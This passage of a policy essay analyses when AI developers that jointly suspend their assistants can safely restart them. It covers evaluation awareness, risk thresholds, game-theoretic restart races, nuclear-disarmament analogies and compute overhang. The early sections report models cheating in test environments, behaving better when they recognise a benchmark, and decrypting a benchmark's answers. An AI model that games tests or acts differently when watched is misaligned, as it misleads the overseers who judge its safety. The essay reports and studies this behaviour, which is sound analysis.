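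A smaller experiment found the more worrying pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and called it tentative.

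In 43% of transcripts from its own audits of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, Anthropic linked a choice the model made to its recognition of a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little indication of whether those choices became better or worse. Anyone judging a restart would need to know, because an assistant that behaves worse in tests than in use would stay off for longer than it should, while one that behaves better in tests could return with its fault uncorrected. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct either error.

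An auditor might even be unable to reach a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. If A and B had made restarting conditional on that evaluator's approval, the default rule would have decided whether they could restart.

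There are partial remedies. The same paper describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which A might grant an auditor but is unlikely to grant B. A could also replay customers' conversations from before the suspension, which look like ordinary use because they are records of it. Replaying works less well for agents, since each action changes what happens next. In *Evaluation Awareness*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends stronger safeguards after release and better access for outside evaluators. If A can't rule out that its assistant behaved well only because it was being tested, A should restart it more slowly and monitor it more closely.

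### Weighing delay against danger

Since testing never removes all the risk, someone has to choose when to stop waiting. A simple rule is to wait another week if the expected fall in harm exceeds the week's cost. Suppose the harm would be $20 billion and a week offline costs $100 million. Dividing the cost by the harm gives 0.5%, so waiting pays while each week cuts the probability of harm by more than half a percentage point. If A's repairs bring quick gains at first and smaller ones later, the calculation might look like this:

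| Extra week | Probability of harm before | Probability of harm after | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0% | 2.5% | $300 million | $100 million |
| Second | 2.5% | 1.7% | $160 million | $100 million |
| Third | 1.7% | 1.3% | $80 million | $100 million |

Under this rule, A should return after the second week, with a 1.7% chance of disaster remaining. The rule depends only on how fast the risk is falling, so it works badly when repairs have stalled. If another week's work wouldn't reduce the risk, the parties would restart the assistant even at a 10% risk. They must therefore also check that the benefits of running it outweigh the harm they still expect. They should also look more than a week ahead. If a repair due in three weeks would cut the risk by four percentage points, waiting for it is worth $800 million and costs $300 million, so they should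 wait even if the risk doesn't fall in the first two weeks.

The rule also does not account for who bears each cost. A loses the $100 million, but hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the $20 billion. If A expected to pay only $2 billion of that in damages and lost business, a week's delay would benefit A only if it cut the risk by more than five percentage points. In the example, A would restart at once, while the risk was still 4%. Delay also harms customers who depend on the assistant, and their losses may not appear in A's accounts.

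The calculation is of little practical use for the most serious dangers. If the harm were $20 trillion, a week's delay that cost $100 million would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of harm by 0.0005 percentage points, and no available test could detect a change that small. No one can put a credible price on human extinction, either. The parties would do better to agree on how much risk they will accept and what evidence would show that a system is within that limit.

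### Three proposed standards

The easiest standard to write into an agreement is a fixed set of evaluations. A and B would know in advance what they had to pass and would have little to argue about afterwards. But fixed tests can leak or become recognisable. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a case in which a model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Fixed tests also cover only the dangers their writers thought of. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) would require independent testing before any release but warns against relying on evaluations alone.

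In a safety case, the developer chooses its evidence but has to explain why that evidence is enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the method has been in formal use since 1965, when Britain's nuclear industry adopted it. They think AI researchers use the term without adopting enough of the method. They argue that in safety cases for frontier AI, developers tend to present a finished model as safe because they can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also test their planes, but they base their confidence on design decisions made throughout development.

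By that standard, A would have to submit more than its test results. It would have to explain which training decisions let the fault arise and why the repair prevents similar faults, then keep that argument up to date after the assistant returned. B could contest this argument more easily than a test score, and the judge would need expertise to assess it. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely rubber-stamps a decision. They oppose turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the right argument depends on the system and its setting. A and B could still set a few fixed tests as a minimum and require a safety case as well. A bad repair would then fail quickly, but passing the tests would not be enough to restart.

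The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, set out a much broader condition in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025. More than 70,000 signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only with "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and keep control.

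The second condition, public buy-in, matters because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for everyone else. But the statement sets no measure for either condition. A scientific consensus might mean nine out of ten researchers in a survey or the verdict of an appointed panel, and public buy-in might mean a poll or an act of parliament. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that 64% of respondents to a US poll released with the statement said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. This shows support for imposing the ban but doesn't settle how much support would be enough to lift it.

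Scientific consensus also looks distant. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that in September 2026 even OpenAI did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty to show what the ban could look like in practice, thought the ban might have to last for decades.

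These standards suit different suspensions. A and B shouldn't need a national consensus to restart a repaired assistant. But passing a few fixed tests wouldn't be nearly enough to justify building a superintelligence.

### Standards that nobody can meet

Critics of the Statement object that developers may never be able to prove a superintelligence safe, so a ban that lasts until they do could be permanent. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made this argument in a debate with Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball argued that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators check that a plane's many components meet specific standards rather than asking the manufacturer to prove it will never crash. He also argued that researchers would have to build at least large parts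 of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe, and that a law letting only one approved group do so would give that group a dangerous monopoly.

Tegmark answered that he wanted something closer to the approval of medicines. Companies would measure the harms and benefits of their systems, and independent experts with no money at stake would judge whether the harms were small enough to accept. The blogger thezvi, who signed the Statement, likewise doubted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and asked only that the risk be very low.

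Some of the strongest supporters of a halt also reject the demand for proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers no. A programmer might prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't alter a certain memory cell, but real chips don't behave exactly like the diagram, and an attacker can alter the cell by rapidly changing the cells on either side. The website says that society should take justified risks, but that the danger from superintelligence is currently far too great to be justified.

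Proof may be possible in principle. Some researchers have argued from computability theory that nobody could contain a superintelligence, since no procedure can decide how every possible program will behave. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, replies that engineers need to verify only the program at hand, and that they have already done so for an operating system. A frontier model would be much harder to verify, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand.

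PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* considers Nick Bostrom's worry that excessive fear of AI could turn a pause into a permanent taboo, so that people never received AI's benefits. It replies that the pause should cover only the largest general models and have a clearly stated condition for resuming. But it describes that condition in two ways, as a broad technical and democratic consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely, and as the point when "provably safe" AI becomes possible. Developers might achieve that consensus without a proof, and the two sides of a suspension could then disagree about whether it was over. PauseAI also accepts that the pause might never end. Its 2024 proposal says that nobody should ever train such systems if the alignment problem proves unsolvable.

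That position is consistent, since a danger that nobody can fix is a good reason for a permanent suspension. A standard that even a safe system would fail is harder to defend. The parties can check for this before they sign by estimating how often a system of the quality they want would pass. In the earlier example, a system twice as reliable as required had only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 clean sessions. They might instead allow one or two failures in a larger number of sessions.

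Ball's point that a system must be built before it can be tested matters less for a service that already exists, because A can test its repaired assistant while the public service stays off. A ban on developing superintelligence, however, would prevent researchers from building the system they need to study, unless it allowed controlled experiments. For this reason, PauseAI would let an international agency approve some training runs. Biologists did something similar in the 1970s, when they resumed recombinant DNA experiments under containment matched to the estimated risk.

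## How the gain from restarting first can break the agreement

Even if A and B agree on a judge and a safety threshold, they might not wait for the verdict. Either company could restart its assistant within hours, and the one that restarts first might keep some of its rival's customers for good. Each has to guess what the other will do. A company that expects its rival to restart early can decide to restart first, which would end the suspension even if both companies want it to continue.

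### The restart game

Suppose A and B each decide overnight, without knowing the other's decision, whether to restart in the morning or wait for the auditor. A company's payoff is W if both wait, F if it restarts first while the other waits, L if it falls behind by waiting while the other restarts, and M if both restart. The table gives example values, which are the same for both companies.

| | Rival waits | Rival restarts |
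|---|---|---|
| Company waits | W = 10 | L = 0 |
| Company restarts | F = 8 | M = 4 |

W is greater than F here because the customers a company wins by restarting alone don't make up for the risk of running an assistant that may still be dangerous and taking all the blame if someone uses it to attack a hospital. M is greater than L because the danger returns once the rival restarts, so a company that stays off loses customers without making anyone much safer.

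If A believes that B will restart with probability p, waiting gives A an average payoff of (1 − p)W + pL, and restarting gives it (1 − p)F + pM. Restarting is the better choice once p exceeds

p* = (W − F) / ((W − F) + (M − L)).

A loses W − F, here 2, if it restarts when B would have waited. It gains M − L, here 4, if it restarts when B restarts too. These values make p* one-third. A would prefer both companies to wait, but it will restart if it thinks the chance that B will restart is more than one in three.

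Fear can push p past that point even when neither company intends to cheat. Suppose A sees a 20% chance that B needs money so badly that it will restart whatever happens. A would wait if that were the only risk. But B may also restart because it fears that A will. If A puts the chance of that at 20% in the remaining cases, the total is 36% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), and A restarts. B's managers may be making the same calculation about A, so both companies could restart their assistants even though neither was desperate for money.

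Waiting is safer when each company can respond quickly to the other's restart. If B can bring its assistant back soon after it sees A restart, A wins fewer customers by restarting alone, so F might fall to 6. A company that waited also loses less, so L might rise to 2. Then p* is two-thirds, and each company would keep waiting even if it thought its rival slightly more likely than not to restart.

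Economists call a game of this kind a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase smaller game. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight laboratory experiments in which 970 people played stag hunts without talking to each other. Their measure of how much doubt a player can have before cooperating stops being worthwhile has the same formula as p*. Cooperation was more common where p* was higher, and the link grew stronger with practice. By the eighth round, most players cooperated in the two versions where p* was two-thirds. Where p* was between 0.1 and 0.5, cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 90% across versions. A suspension with a p* of one-third can therefore hold, but whether it does depends on things the payoffs don't capture, such as whether the players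 expect to meet again.

### When restarting alone is better than waiting

Now suppose the customers A could win are worth more, so that F is 12 and the other payoffs stay the same. If B waits, A gets 12 by restarting and 10 by waiting. If B restarts, A gets 4 by restarting and 0 by waiting. Each does better by restarting, whatever it believes the other will do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both restart and get 4, although both would have got 10 by waiting.

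Axios called the AI companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, because a laboratory that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed, acknowledged that slowing down alone was too risky for any laboratory. But this shows only that M is greater than L, which is also true in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would carry on even if it were certain that its rivals would stop, whereas the petition's signatories presumably hope that their employers would stop in that case.

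The remedy depends on which game the companies are in. In a stag hunt, A may need only good evidence that B's assistant is still off and that B isn't preparing to restart. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would restart even with a live view of B's idle servers, so the parties have to change the payoffs. A penalty of 4 for restarting alone would lower F from 12 to 8 and restore the stag hunt, with a p* of one-third. A penalty of 2 would make F equal to W and set p* to zero, so any doubt about B would make A restart.

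A suspension can also change from one game to the other as repairs proceed, because F includes the expected harm from running a faulty assistant. Suppose restarting alone would bring A 14 in customers and revenue. F is 8 while the expected harm is 6, and rises to 12 once repairs have cut the harm to 2, even though the assistant may still be far below the safety threshold. The pressure to restart may therefore be strongest late in a suspension, when the systems are safer but the auditor hasn't cleared them.

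### How a known end date unravels

Suppose companies A and B agree to keep their assistants off for 100 days. The expected harm from running an assistant for a day is 10 units on day 0 and falls steadily to zero on day 100. Each day that one company runs its assistant alone, it takes customers worth 3 units from the other, which can respond a day later.

If A expects B to return on day 100, A does better by returning on day 99, because it gains 3 units and risks only 0.1 units of harm. B can foresee this and return on day 98, when the harm is 0.2. A can foresee that too, and each company keeps wanting to return a day before the other until the harm reaches 3 units, on day 70. The 100-day suspension therefore ends on day 70, because returning on day 69 would risk 3.1 units of harm for a gain of 3.

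Neither company gets the 3 units for restarting first, because both restart on the same day. Each bears the harm from 30 extra days of operation, which adds up to 46.5 units. No company would knowingly accept that much harm for a one-day lead. They reach day 70 because at each step a company weighs the lead against the harm from only one more day, and treats the harm from the later days as unavoidable.

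A faster response doesn't stop this by itself. If each company could respond in a tenth of a day, its rival could still restart a tenth of a day ahead. The rival would gain only 0.3 units but risk only a tenth of a day's harm, so the suspension would still end on day 70. A faster response helps if the agreement allows a first restart only at one fixed hour each day. A company that restarts ahead of its rival then risks a full day's extra harm to gain 0.3 units, and the unravelling stops on day 97.

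A penalty can also stop the unravelling early, depending on who has to pay it. If a company pays 2 units only when it restarts while its rival is still waiting, a day's lead is worth only 1, and the unravelling stops on day 90. A penalty of 3 prevents it altogether. If every company that restarts before day 100 pays 2 units, including one that is only responding to its rival, A still gains 0.9 by restarting on day 99. Once both companies expect to pay the charge anyway, it no longer discourages them from restarting another day earlier, and they end up back on day 70. In this example, a flat charge must exceed 2.9 units to prevent the first step.

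If the end date is uncertain, a company can't plan to restart a day early. Suppose the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with F at 12 are weekly, and the suspension continues for another week with probability q. A company that restarts alone gets 12 once and then 4 in each later week, because its rival responds. Waiting brings 10 a week. The two choices are equally good when 10/(1 − q) = 12 + 4q/(1 − q), which gives q = 1/4. In general, waiting can be at least as good as restarting first if q is at least (F − W)/(F − M). If both companies knew which week was the last, both would restart in that week. Knowing this, neither would have a reason to wait in the week before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

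This protection lasts only while the date remains hard to predict. If A and B can tell from the auditor's interim results that clearance is about three weeks away, they again have a date they can try to restart before. The uncertainty also leaves customers and staff unable to plan, because the systems might return next week or next year.

### What happened when people knew the last round

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested the effect of a known ending on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played prisoner's dilemmas against anonymous partners, and no two met in more than one match. In half the sessions, everyone knew how many rounds a match would last. In the others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued. Dal Bó matched the average lengths, so a four-round match could be compared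 with one that had a 75% chance of continuing after each round, which gives an average of four rounds.

When players knew the game would end after four rounds, 10.63% cooperated in the last round, about the same as in games that lasted only one round. When the ending was uncertain, 34.58% cooperated in the fourth round. Cooperation already differed in the first round, at 34.58% with a known ending and 46.20% with an uncertain one.

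Dal Bó also compared two versions of the game with different payoffs. In both, a player who defected alone got 100 points and one who cooperated alone got 10. In the first version, players got 65 points each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected. By the formula above, waiting can be the better choice in this version only if the chance of another round is at least 54%. In the second version, the payoffs were 75 and 45, which lowers the minimum chance to 45%. When the actual chance was 50%, both players cooperated in 3.17% of outcomes in the first version and 18.83% in the second. The small change in payoffs had a large effect because it moved the minimum from just above the actual chance to just below it.

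Even so, players cooperated only about 38% of the time across all rounds of the most favourable games, which had a 75% chance of continuing. Experience also doesn't make an agreement hold when the incentives are wrong. In a later experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), each subject played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Cooperation declined to low levels as the players learned, where the payoffs and the chance of continuing could not support it.

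The students were playing for cents, and none of them risked harming anyone. Executives might be more careful if hospitals were at stake, or less patient if their company might not survive the wait. The experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how many companies would wait to restart.

### The race to be first

Economists developed the theory of such races to explain when companies adopt new technology. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two companies choosing when to adopt a technology that becomes cheaper over time. Waiting saves money, but the first to adopt earns more until the other follows. If one company planned to adopt at a moment when leading was better than following, its rival would adopt just before it. This threat moves the first adoption earlier, to the point where leading is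 no more profitable than following.

Fudenberg and Tirole found that when the gain from going first is small enough, both companies can do better by waiting and adopting together at a later date that suits them both. A and B therefore need to make the first-mover advantage small compared with what they would both lose by returning early, but they don't have to remove it entirely. The result that leading and following become equally profitable holds for two companies but does not generally extend to larger groups.

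In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) tested a similar race with 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student watched the value of an investment fluctuate on a screen. The value tended to rise, but the opportunity to invest could vanish at any moment. A student playing alone who invested earned the current value minus a private cost of between 50 and 80 points. The students played alone for ten periods, then in groups of three for 25 periods, with new rivals each time. In a group, the first to invest took the whole profit and the other two got nothing.

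Students playing alone typically waited until the value reached about 80 in one version of the experiment and 87 in another, where the opportunity usually lasted longer. With rivals, they invested at about 66 or 67 in both versions, so the chance of a longer-lasting opportunity made them more patient only when nobody could take it. Over the 25 periods, they learned to accept smaller profits rather than to hold back together. The published version of the paper (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) reported the same main effect, that competition drastically lowers the value at which people invest.

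This suggests that even if another month of repairs would make their assistants much better, A and B might not wait much longer. But the experiment exaggerates the pressure, because the winner took everything. If A restarts first, B can still return and keep most of its customers.

### Why more rivals make waiting harder

Suppose five developers are in the suspension, and a restart by any of them would leave those still waiting with L. If p* is one-third, a developer should wait only if the chance that all four rivals will wait is at least two-thirds. If the four decide independently, each must be at least 90% likely to wait, compared with 67% if there were only one rival.

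John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested the effect of group size in 1990, in experiments that Crawford (1991) describes in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking. Each student's payoff rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. A player who chose 7 earned only $0.10 if someone else chose 1, but choosing 1 guaranteed $0.70.

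For a player choosing between 7 and 1, these payoffs give a p* of one-half, so in a pair, choosing 7 is worthwhile if the partner is more than 50% likely to do the same. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 players has to be about 95% likely to choose 7. The results followed that pattern. In groups of 14 to 16, 72% of players had dropped to the lowest effort within ten rounds. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of players had reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters paired players with a new partner every round, effort showed no clear trend.

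Earlier success at coordinating did little to keep the large groups coordinated later. In one stage the experimenters made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% of players chose 7, the highest level. When effort became costly again, 84% dropped to the lowest level within five rounds. If a joint suspension held while the rivals had nothing to sell, that would therefore be weak evidence that it would hold once one of them had a product ready.

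These games are harsher than many real agreements, because a single player could ruin the outcome for everyone. In related experiments with groups of nine, the reward depended on the group's median effort, so one low choice did little damage. Those groups settled near their starting level instead of falling to the lowest effort. A suspension among five developers is similarly more robust if the other four can ignore a restart by the smallest, and much less robust if the developer that restarts serves half the market.

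The players in these experiments also couldn't coordinate openly, as A and B could if antitrust law allowed it. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on tacit collusion that varied both payoffs and the number of players. It extends the measure of how much players can doubt each other and still cooperate from two players to larger groups. The extended model predicted when players would cooperate, but it stopped predicting the outcome when the experimenters supplied an explicit coordination device, which removed the players' doubts about each other. Talking could help five developers more than two if doubt is the main problem, but talking alone would achieve little if each would restart whatever the others did.

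### Schelling's argument about disarmament

The economist Thomas Schelling described a race of this kind between countries that had given up nuclear weapons. In his 1962 article "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", he wrote that "nothing can erase the memory of weapons and how to build them" (quoted in the 2016 blog post *Fewer Nukes Could Make the World Less Safe*). Disarmed countries could rearm even after a war had started, so peace between them would still depend on deterrence, with each side knowing that the other could rearm too.

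Schelling returned to the question in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), after four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had revived the goal of abolition. He thought it more useful to draw up a schedule of how many weapons a disarmed country's government could build, and by when, than to ask whether the country "has" the bomb, which he considered misleading. The United States took about five years to build its first two weapons, while India, which already knows how, might need a few weeks or less.

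Schelling concluded that if the nuclear powers disarmed, "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis". Each government would expect the others to start rebuilding weapons and would hurry to start first. The winner could attack its rivals' laboratories, or threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors in. Former nuclear powers would therefore keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of each other's facilities to strike. Schelling thought inspectors couldn't offer much reassurance, because the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

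In the restart game, this argument mainly concerns L. If falling behind means losing a war, L might be −94 instead of 0. With W at 10, F at 8 and M at 4, p* then drops from one-third to 2%. Almost any suspicion would set off the race, even if both governments would prefer to stay disarmed.

Preparations can make a company suspect that its rival is about to restart. Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that before the First World War, a country got ready for war by the same steps it would take to start one. Similarly, an AI company that loads its model onto servers and books computing power may only be making sure it can respond quickly, but it looks to its rival as if it is about to restart.

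Alex Bollfrass, a disarmament researcher at the Stimson Center, replied in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass, 2009) that Schelling had exaggerated what the winner would gain. A few nuclear weapons can destroy cities, but Bollfrass argued that destroying cities has not won wars, which end when armies face defeat. In his view, the major powers would have accepted this before disarming, or they would have kept their weapons. They would also have agreed to respond quickly to a violation with conventional forces. Bollfrass conceded that every responsible government would have a plan to rearm, but he expected it to weigh the drawbacks before using it.

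He also thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material to stay close to having a weapon. Any government that hid plutonium would have to guard it, and inspectors can look for the guards and fences as well as the plutonium. On this view, rearmament would be slower and easier to notice than Schelling feared, which raises p*.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that anyone would enforce such an agreement. In *Waltz Responds*, he imagined a powerful country announcing that it had quietly built up a large stock of nuclear bombs again, and asked how countries with only conventional weapons would react. He did not believe they would attack. His objection is strongest once the state has an arsenal that others fear, and Bollfrass's answer works best if they discover the violation before then.

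Another weakness in Bollfrass's argument is that relations between countries can deteriorate after they disarm. He may be right that a disarmed world would begin with better relations, because countries would have resolved their worst conflicts before giving up their weapons. But AI companies could enter a suspension without trusting each other at all, because an incident like the hospital attack might force them to stop within a day.

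How well Schelling's argument fits AI depends on what the first mover could do with its lead. Restarting a chatbot ten days early doesn't let A stop B from restarting its own. If B has kept its service ready, it can also respond in far less time than the weeks Schelling imagined for India. His argument fits better if the suspended system could attack a rival's computers, or speed up its owner's research enough to make the lead permanent. A party could lengthen that lead by preparing in secret, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961, or by using a compute overhang to start at full scale.

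### How much would a company really gain?

Bollfrass's question about the value of going first applies to ordinary AI services too. If all of B's customers would return when B restarts, A would gain little more than ten days of extra revenue. Restarting first becomes much more valuable if the customers who move to A stay there.

Suppose each customer pays $20 a month, and 40% of B's ten million customers move to A while B is off. During those ten days, the four million newcomers bring A about $27 million. If they all return to B afterwards, the gain ends there. If a quarter of them stay, they bring A another $240 million over the following year. A's gain therefore depends more on how many customers stay than on how many move.

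Surveys of business customers from 2025 offer some evidence on both points. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, found that only 11% of surveyed companies had switched AI vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to newer models from their existing vendor. In a survey of 100 chief information officers by Andreessen Horowitz, another venture capital firm, 37% said their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some said switching was becoming harder as they built more complex processes around particular models.

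If A restarts first, B's customers have to choose between A and nothing, so B could lose them faster than the ordinary rate of 11% a year. At that rate, which applies when customers can stay with a working product, B would lose only about 0.3% of them, or 30,000 people, in ten days. The same inertia that kept customers with B could then keep them with A, especially if they had rebuilt their work around A's assistant. A longer suspension would give them more time to do so.

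Companies that already use several models can move to A quickly because they have accounts and working connections. They can also move back quickly, so A gains their business while it runs alone but is less likely to keep it. Customers who use only one assistant leave more slowly but are more valuable to whoever wins them. The first-mover advantage is largest among customers willing to move once but not twice, and neither survey measured how many there are.

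Both surveys also predate the AI agents of 2026, and both covered businesses, whose reasons for staying may differ from those of a person paying for a chatbot. The surveys support treating the gain from restarting first as real but uncertain, with F above W in some markets and below it in others. They don't apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, where the gain is a technical lead. The rival can't see that restart, so it may not respond until the lead is large.

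## What the parties do while they are suspended

A suspended company still has engineers to pay, servers to use or leave idle, and customers who want to know when it will return. If A spends those weeks preparing to reopen and B doesn't, A can return whenever it likes, and B will need days to follow. Buying chips and continuing research can give a similar advantage with the next model. The companies' choices during the suspension therefore help set the payoffs in the restart game, including how much A gains by going first.

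### Readiness and hedging

A company can stay ready to restart by keeping its model loaded on reserved servers, retaining the staff who run it, and keeping customers with extended subscriptions or an older model that the agreement permits. These steps discourage a rival from restarting first because they shorten the time it would run alone. In the earlier example, A gained about $27 million by running alone for ten days. If B could reopen in half a day, A would gain less than $1.4 million.

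The same steps make it easier for B to return early and harder for A to notice in advance. A company that is ready only has to let users log in, while one starting from nothing has to book servers, call back staff and warn customers, and its rival may hear about it.

Suppose a company that has let its service lapse needs ten days to reopen. A's head start then depends on how ready B is and on when B notices what A is doing:

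| Situation | A's head start |
|---|---|
| Neither is ready, and B notices A's preparations after two days | 2 days |
| Neither is ready, and A hides its preparations | 10 days |
| Only A is ready | 10 days |
| Both are ready, and B responds in half a day | Half a day |

The head start is short if both companies are ready to restart, or if neither is and each can see the other preparing. Each company would like to be the only one ready, because its head start would then be long. An agreement could therefore allow both the same standby servers and staff, or require both to stand down and admit inspectors. Standing down gives executives or officials several days to intervene before anyone restarts, whereas if both companies are ready, a false rumour that B has restarted could lead A to restart within hours.

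A could commit to staying suspended by leasing its servers to other users for three months. B could check the lease, and A couldn't restart quickly without breaking it. But B would then be tempted to restart first, knowing A would be slow to respond, unless B had signed a similar lease. Staying ready to restart is also expensive because reserved servers earn nothing, so a small developer might have to give up its readiness while a richer rival keeps its own.

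Standby servers do little to shorten a training run, so a company that wants a head start with a new model has to accumulate chips and methods, or train the model in secret.

### Compute overhang

Suppose a company's usable computing power doubles every six months. The compute used to train AI models has grown at about that rate since the early 2010s, according to research cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). After an 18-month halt, which covers three doublings, the company would have eight times its original computing power. It could use all of that for its first new training run, skipping the models with two and four times the original compute that its engineers might otherwise have built and studied first.

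*Pause For Thought*, a 2023 account of a debate among people worried about AI, sets out the main argument that a pause can backfire. It concludes that a short pause replaces gradual progress with a sudden jump, because the pause barely slows the discovery of better methods and doesn't slow the improvement of chips at all. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and correct faults while their systems are still fairly simple.

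The company could also use its extra chips to repeat an old run faster. If the work divides perfectly, a run that used to take 90 days would take about 11. That would help a company respond to a rival's restart, but it would also leave inspectors much less time to discover a secret run.

Gan's model assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so an eightfold increase in compute makes research only about 2.8 times as fast. In the model, a laboratory that restarts after a year has four times its original compute. It can follow its old schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. The parties would have to agree to limit capability research in this way, because a rival that used all its compute for capability would overtake the laboratory.

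How many chips companies buy during a suspension depends partly on what it halts. If it switches off public AI services, the companies lose revenue and have less reason to buy more chips. They keep most of that reason if only training stops, because they still need chips to run their existing models. Computing power may also grow at different rates. If A's doubles every six months and B's every twelve, and they start an 18-month suspension with equal amounts, A would end it with about 2.8 times as much as B.

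The parties can limit the overhang by limiting chips as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a moratorium on making new AI chips. A few dozen advanced factories make them, and rival governments could check independently that those factories had stopped. Research needs its own limits, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that caps on compute alone were unlikely to dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. But a ban on capability research can obstruct safety research. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected officials to delay safety projects while they checked whether the results would make AI more capable.

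Another reply is that the parties can lift the limits slowly, so the extra compute comes into use in stages. Belrose expected this to be politically difficult, because countries inside the pause would face growing pressure to lift it all at once as those outside caught up.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would allow an enormous overhang. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while the agreement held back software. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks, and in 2040 less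 than a day. A government that broke the agreement could also adopt every banned method almost instantly.

Plan A would make the growth reversible. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes kill switches that would let each country destroy the computing power its rival had built since the deal. Forethought doubts that a government would use them. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres but would then lose its own, and the Americans might already have copied their models elsewhere. China would suffer certain and enormous economic damage without improving its position in the race.

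Forethought leans towards the opposite plan of freezing chips while letting software improve slowly. It acknowledges that extra compute may be the safer route to more capable AI, because developers can then use large models that reason in readable text. It also acknowledges that software leaks to covert projects more easily than hardware. But governments that freeze chips first can still build them later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

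### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited uranium enrichment so that Iran, if it broke the agreement, would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb. Inspectors and foreign governments would have that year to notice and respond. A proposal published in September 2026 applies the same design to AI. It would cap permitted models well below the level at which AI can improve itself without human help or could enable an attack with biological weapons. It would set the cap so that a skilled and well-funded team starting there would still need two to three years to reach that level.

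The author's minimum is one year, which should give slow institutions time to act. Any time beyond that is a margin for error. AI models help to build their successors, so the later stages of development take less time than the earlier ones, and nobody can predict the pace well. Governments can still respond if a cap meant to provide three years provides only one, but they may not be able to if a cap meant to provide one year provides only four months. The author contrasts this with uranium, where enriching the first half of the material doesn't speed up enriching the second. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time uranium reaches power-station grade, which is why the Iran agreement capped the level of enrichment as well as the amount.

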